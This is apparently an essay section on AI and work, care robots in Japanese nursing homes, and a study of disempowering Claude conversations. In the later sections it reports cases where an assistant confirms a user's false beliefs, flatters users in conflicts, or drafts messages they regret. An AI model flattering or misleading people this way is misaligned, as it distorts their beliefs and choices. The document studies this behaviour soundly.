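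In the trials of learning with AI, people have a task and let the machine do it. A closed entry route is worse for learners, because they never get the task. The Fields medallists have a related concern, since they set problems for students largely to develop the abilities that research requires. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the declaration, describes this kind of learning in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). At about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a general rule about powers while studying the differences between successive cubes. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier, and Gowers learned a lot because he didn't know that. A child can still learn this way when a machine has the answer, but a junior employee can do so only if somebody is willing to pay for the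 attempt.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for AI's effect on jobs in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. Their August 2025 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors.

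AI isn't the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the same pattern when they compared occupations within the same firm and when they excluded technology firms, so a general slowdown at some employers can't be the whole explanation. But a fall in demand for programmers in particular could still be part of it. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect hiring.

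The best contrary evidence comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But most people in these occupations already had jobs, so the average could stay flat even if beginners found fewer openings. The American studies make it plausible that the entry route is narrowing, but they do not show how much of this AI caused or whether it will last.

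### Life with less work

If AI eventually does much of the work that people now do for pay, people might find the meaning they got from work in other activities. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) examines two versions of this idea. The modest version is that hobbies, families, clubs and volunteering also give life meaning. Danaher goes further and argues that these are often better sources of meaning, because paid work comes with hierarchies and little freedom. He notes that people already excel, contribute, find community and gain status in their leisure, and would do so more if they didn't have to spend their days earning a living. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work may seem so central to a meaningful life only because adults spend most of their time on it.

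Gheaus and Herzog's own reasoning partly supports this reply. They care about how society distributes the goods of work mainly because jobs leave people too little time to find those goods elsewhere. They accept that their case would be weaker if people worked much shorter hours or received a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

Scripter grants that people could live meaningful lives without jobs. His objection is about the transition, when some people have lost their jobs but most still have theirs. While a job is still a sign of respectability, people without one are likely to see themselves as failures, even if they have plenty of clubs to join. Jobs also give people an organisation to contribute through, and volunteers may struggle to find an equivalent.

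The rest of the problem lies in people's own histories. A long-haul truck driver may have spent thirty years building his identity around life on the road. If self-driving trucks replace him, music and sport are also worthwhile, but he may have neither the training nor the desire for them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He thinks AI makes it worse because it could eliminate a whole occupation quickly, leaving people little time to adapt and no similar job to move to. A basic income would replace the driver's wages but not what driving meant to him.

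This convincingly describes what displaced workers lose, but it doesn't show that a society with less work would be worse once people had adapted to it. Someone who grew up without expecting a career would have no such identity to lose. Scripter accepts this and limits his claim to the transition. Danaher worries that, in the long run, AI could also take over much of the intellectual and moral activity that people would turn to instead of work.

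Young people who can't get a first job fall between the two positions. Few 22-year-olds have built a life around an occupation, so they have less to give up than the truck driver and may find it easier to look for meaning elsewhere. But they would be looking while the older people they would have worked with still had careers, and without the income or skills a first job would have given them.

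## How automated care and personal advice affect dignity and independence

The old fear of relying too much on machines, mentioned in the roadmap, also applies to people's emotional capacities. People exercise those capacities largely by caring for others and making decisions about their own lives, and machines now help with both.

In care, automation is often convenient for someone other than the person who lives with the result. When a nursing home manager buys a lifting robot, it protects care workers' backs, but the residents it lifts may have had no say. The objection that people choose automation freely has little force when the resident hasn't chosen it. It is much stronger for chatbots, because people choose to consult them about their relationships and careers.

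### What care robots do

Care robots are more common in Japan than almost anywhere else. The Japanese government counts a machine as a robot if it can sense information, make decisions based on it and act physically. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, analysed a 2017 survey in which 26% of 857 Japanese nursing homes had at least one robot.

| Robot | What it does | Human work it takes over | Homes with one |
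|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help | Looking in on residents | 14.9% |
| Transfer | Helps staff move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair | Lifting | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps a resident walk, bathe or use the toilet | Lending a supporting arm | 5.3% |
| Communication | Offers comfort and interaction | Keeping someone company | 2.8% |

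Companion robots raise the hardest ethical questions, but they were the least common of the four types, so the Japanese evidence is mostly about machines used for monitoring and lifting.

### What residents and carers might lose

Physical help and company usually come from the same person. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) points out that many frail older people have regular contact only with the staff who wash, lift and feed them or clean their rooms. Even a robot that cleaned perfectly could leave someone lonelier if it replaced one of these staff.

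How a care robot affects residents depends largely on what the home does with the staff time it saves. If the home keeps the same staff, residents get the robot's help on top of the human attention they already had. If it cuts staff or takes in more residents, each resident gets less human attention. Sparrow and Sparrow expect homes to cut staff, whatever the robots' designers intend, because wages make up 75–80% of the running costs of high-care homes in Australia.

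They also think residents would lose some control over their lives. A woman who tells the cleaner where to put her armchair is making a small decision, and part of its value is that another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot could move the chair to the same spot, but it couldn't give her that recognition, which has more to do with dignity than with self-actualisation.

Sparrow and Sparrow's most controversial claim is that giving lonely people robot companions is unethical because it is akin to deception. They argue that the comfort depends on people believing the robot is something it isn't, such as a friend who cares. This is convincing in the case of a person with dementia who thinks a robot pet is alive, but less so for someone who knows what the robot is and enjoys it anyway, as people enjoy characters in novels.

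In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) considers how care robots affect carers, whom she thinks the debate had neglected. She argues that caring has moral value for the carer, and that some of this value comes only from doing it. For example, a son who looks after his mother may learn patience by answering the same question for the tenth time. If a machine answers her, he has less opportunity to learn it. This is a concrete example of the fear described in the roadmap, but it concerns an emotional capacity instead of a skill like translation. Vallor also thinks robots could help carers sustain or enrich the care they give. A son who no longer has to lift his mother might have more patience for her questions.

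Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, distinguishes the dignity inherent in every human life, which nobody can take away, from forms of dignity that people can have to a greater or lesser degree. Sharkey then uses the capability approach, which judges how well a life is going by what the person is able to do and be. By this standard, a robot can increase or reduce dignity. A man who can reach the toilet with a mobility robot, instead of ringing for a carer and waiting, gains independence and privacy. If a monitoring device means that nobody checks on him in person any more, he may be safer but lonelier.

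### Do robots replace staff?

Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction about staffing is testable, but simply comparing homes with and without robots could be misleading. In the 2017 survey, homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager and to be trying to improve wages to keep staff. Differences in staffing between the two groups could therefore be due to good management rather than robots.

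Eggleston and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in regional subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, began helping nursing homes buy robots, typically paying half the cost up to about $1,000 per robot. By 2017 some planned to subsidise about one robot for every home, while others planned none. Where a home is located affects how cheaply it can get a robot but, the team assumes, has no other connection with its staffing once they allow for local conditions. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, the calculation is

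effect of robots = difference in staffing ÷ difference in share of homes with robots

Suppose the share of homes with robots was 10 percentage points higher in prefectures with generous subsidies, and homes there had 2.6% more staff on average. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, that extra tenth of homes accounts for the whole difference, so robots must have raised staffing in those homes by about 26%.

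The team's actual estimate was also about 26% more staff. The added staff were all non-regular employees, who have more flexible contracts and fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of regular employees did not change significantly. Homes with robots were also less likely to report difficulty keeping staff.

*Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*, an earlier account of the project from the Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that homes with robots had only 3–8% more staff than homes without them, after allowing for other known differences. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes that struggle to hire may be keener to buy robots. Such homes would have had fewer staff to begin with, so a simple comparison would understate the robots' effect on staffing.

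That is plausible, but the larger estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 46%, so chance could explain much of the gap between the two figures. An average home had about 80 staff, so the estimate implies about 20 extra people, which seems a large effect for a few machines. The subsidies also came from a fund that paid for other improvements to care. The team allowed for other subsidies, such as those for recruitment, and found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without robot subsidies, but it can't rule out every other difference. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* overstates the evidence in saying that the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effect of robots.

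Still, these results count against the prediction that homes will use robots to cut staff, at least in Japan. Sparrow and Sparrow were thinking of an increasingly for-profit sector under pressure to save money. The Japanese homes were all non-profit and in a country with too few care workers, so they had more reason to use robots to retain staff. The survey also counted workers rather than hours. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers, its staff count rises, but residents get no more time with carers and may see more unfamiliar faces.

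### How residents fared

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed Japanese nursing homes about staffing and residents' care in early 2020 and again in 2022. As homes adopted more robots, they kept more of their staff, restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. Robots took over a larger share of some tasks, and care workers put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. ITIF (2024), an American technology-policy think tank, puts the fall in pressure ulcers at 26%.

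ITIF describes this as an effect of robots, but the study shows only a correlation. Lee and colleagues controlled for some management practices, but they had no equivalent of the subsidies to separate the robots' effects from those of good management. The link with monitoring robots is plausible, however, because staff who get an alert when a confused resident climbs out of bed have less reason to restrain him.

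The drop in restraint use bears most directly on dignity, because it concerns what staff do to a resident's body and freedom. The results on falls are harder to interpret. According to the team's summary for the Cato Institute, homes with more mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move about more. A home could prevent nearly all falls by keeping everyone in bed, so some of the extra falls may result from greater independence. But a broken hip can permanently end that independence, and the summary doesn't show how serious the falls were.

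### What the measures miss

None of these measures shows whether staff listened to residents, whether residents minded the monitoring, or whether they felt less alone. Researchers would have to ask residents to find out, but the Japanese teams mostly asked managers. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, Eggleston and colleagues found that 86% agreed that wearable transfer robots reduced workers' physical burden, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved their mental stress.

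Managers and workers may also welcome changes that residents regret. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their visits to residents' rooms. That figure would not show whether residents wanted those visits. One less check at night is a relief to a light sleeper, but for somebody who has spoken to nobody all day, it may be the loss of human contact that Sparrow and Sparrow feared.

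In research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues, nursing staff were more willing to accept robots for heavy or indirect work than for bathing, feeding and companionship. Family carers in Hungary were also hesitant about using robots for feeding and personal care. People who receive care might have different preferences. Some would find it less embarrassing to be washed by a machine than by a stranger, while others might find a talking robot pet patronising. The same research includes suggestive evidence that robots can improve older people's mood and reduce loneliness, but a person can enjoy a companion robot and still feel that her family should have visited.

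Sparrow and Sparrow would test the ethics of care robots through deliberation that includes older people. The roadmap also calls for public deliberation. This would be more useful if the participants had lived with the robots, since a night monitor is hard to judge from a description.

### Personal decisions handed to chatbots

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were giving up their own judgement in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Their term for this is "situational disempowerment", which covers three things, each a matter of degree:

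1. believing things about the world that are false
2. making value judgements that don't reflect one's own values
3. acting in ways that don't fit those values

This is close to a lack of self-actualisation in the roadmap's sense. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered, according to Sharma and colleagues.

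People's values are rarely clear from a conversation, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that government agents are following him, call a user's partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to copy. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for this potential, from "none" to "severe".

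According to Anthropic, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The risk was greatest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

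These figures are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, many "moderate" cases could still have been rated "severe" or the reverse. The team also counted conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the severe cases. Even so, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

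People can delegate an important task and still use their own judgement. Anthropic (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford examined Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found that over half involved delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. Yet people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. A person who asks for a draft of a difficult letter and then rewrites it may come to understand her own position better.

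### Companionship without a robot

In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but chatbots now do so without a body. Sharma and colleagues found severe emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations with Claude. When attachment was moderate or severe, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner.

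In one group of severe cases, more than half of the users said the romance was real and not role play. They presumably knew they were talking to software, so deception in the ordinary sense doesn't explain what is wrong, if anything is. Another of Sparrow and Sparrow's arguments fits better. They argue that friends and even pets have their own, often inconvenient, needs, and that meeting them is part of what makes the relationship worth having. People who get most of their company from a chatbot have few such needs to meet, so they get less practice in giving way to another person, which is close to Vallor's worry about carers.

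### Do users approve?

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

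This seems to support the roadmap's distinction between what people want and what they endorse on reflection. But the drop in approval is partly a result of the method, because the team used regret as one sign of these cases. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. So ratings can fail to reflect the harm when a person has lost touch with reality.

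The ratings also matter because many companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and found that picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Training of this kind may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't reliably reduce it.

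### Why chat logs can't show lasting harm

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately. If a man follows Claude's advice to leave his job and regrets it a year later, he may never return to say so, or may not connect the regret with the advice. The team therefore thinks the cases of actual harm it found, such as messages people regretted sending, are probably a lower limit. But good results from advice go unseen too, and the potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm, because some people who ask "what should I do?" will ignore the answer and others would have made a worse decision alone.

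The logs also don't show whether people become less able to decide for themselves. Finding out would require something like the learning trials, in which researchers tested people after taking the AI away. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect changes in who used Claude, what they were willing to tell it or which conversations they chose to rate.

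Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social wellbeing. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. People learn to make up after a quarrel by doing it, and they have less reason to try if their adviser keeps telling them they were right, though one such conversation would hardly destroy their ability to do so.
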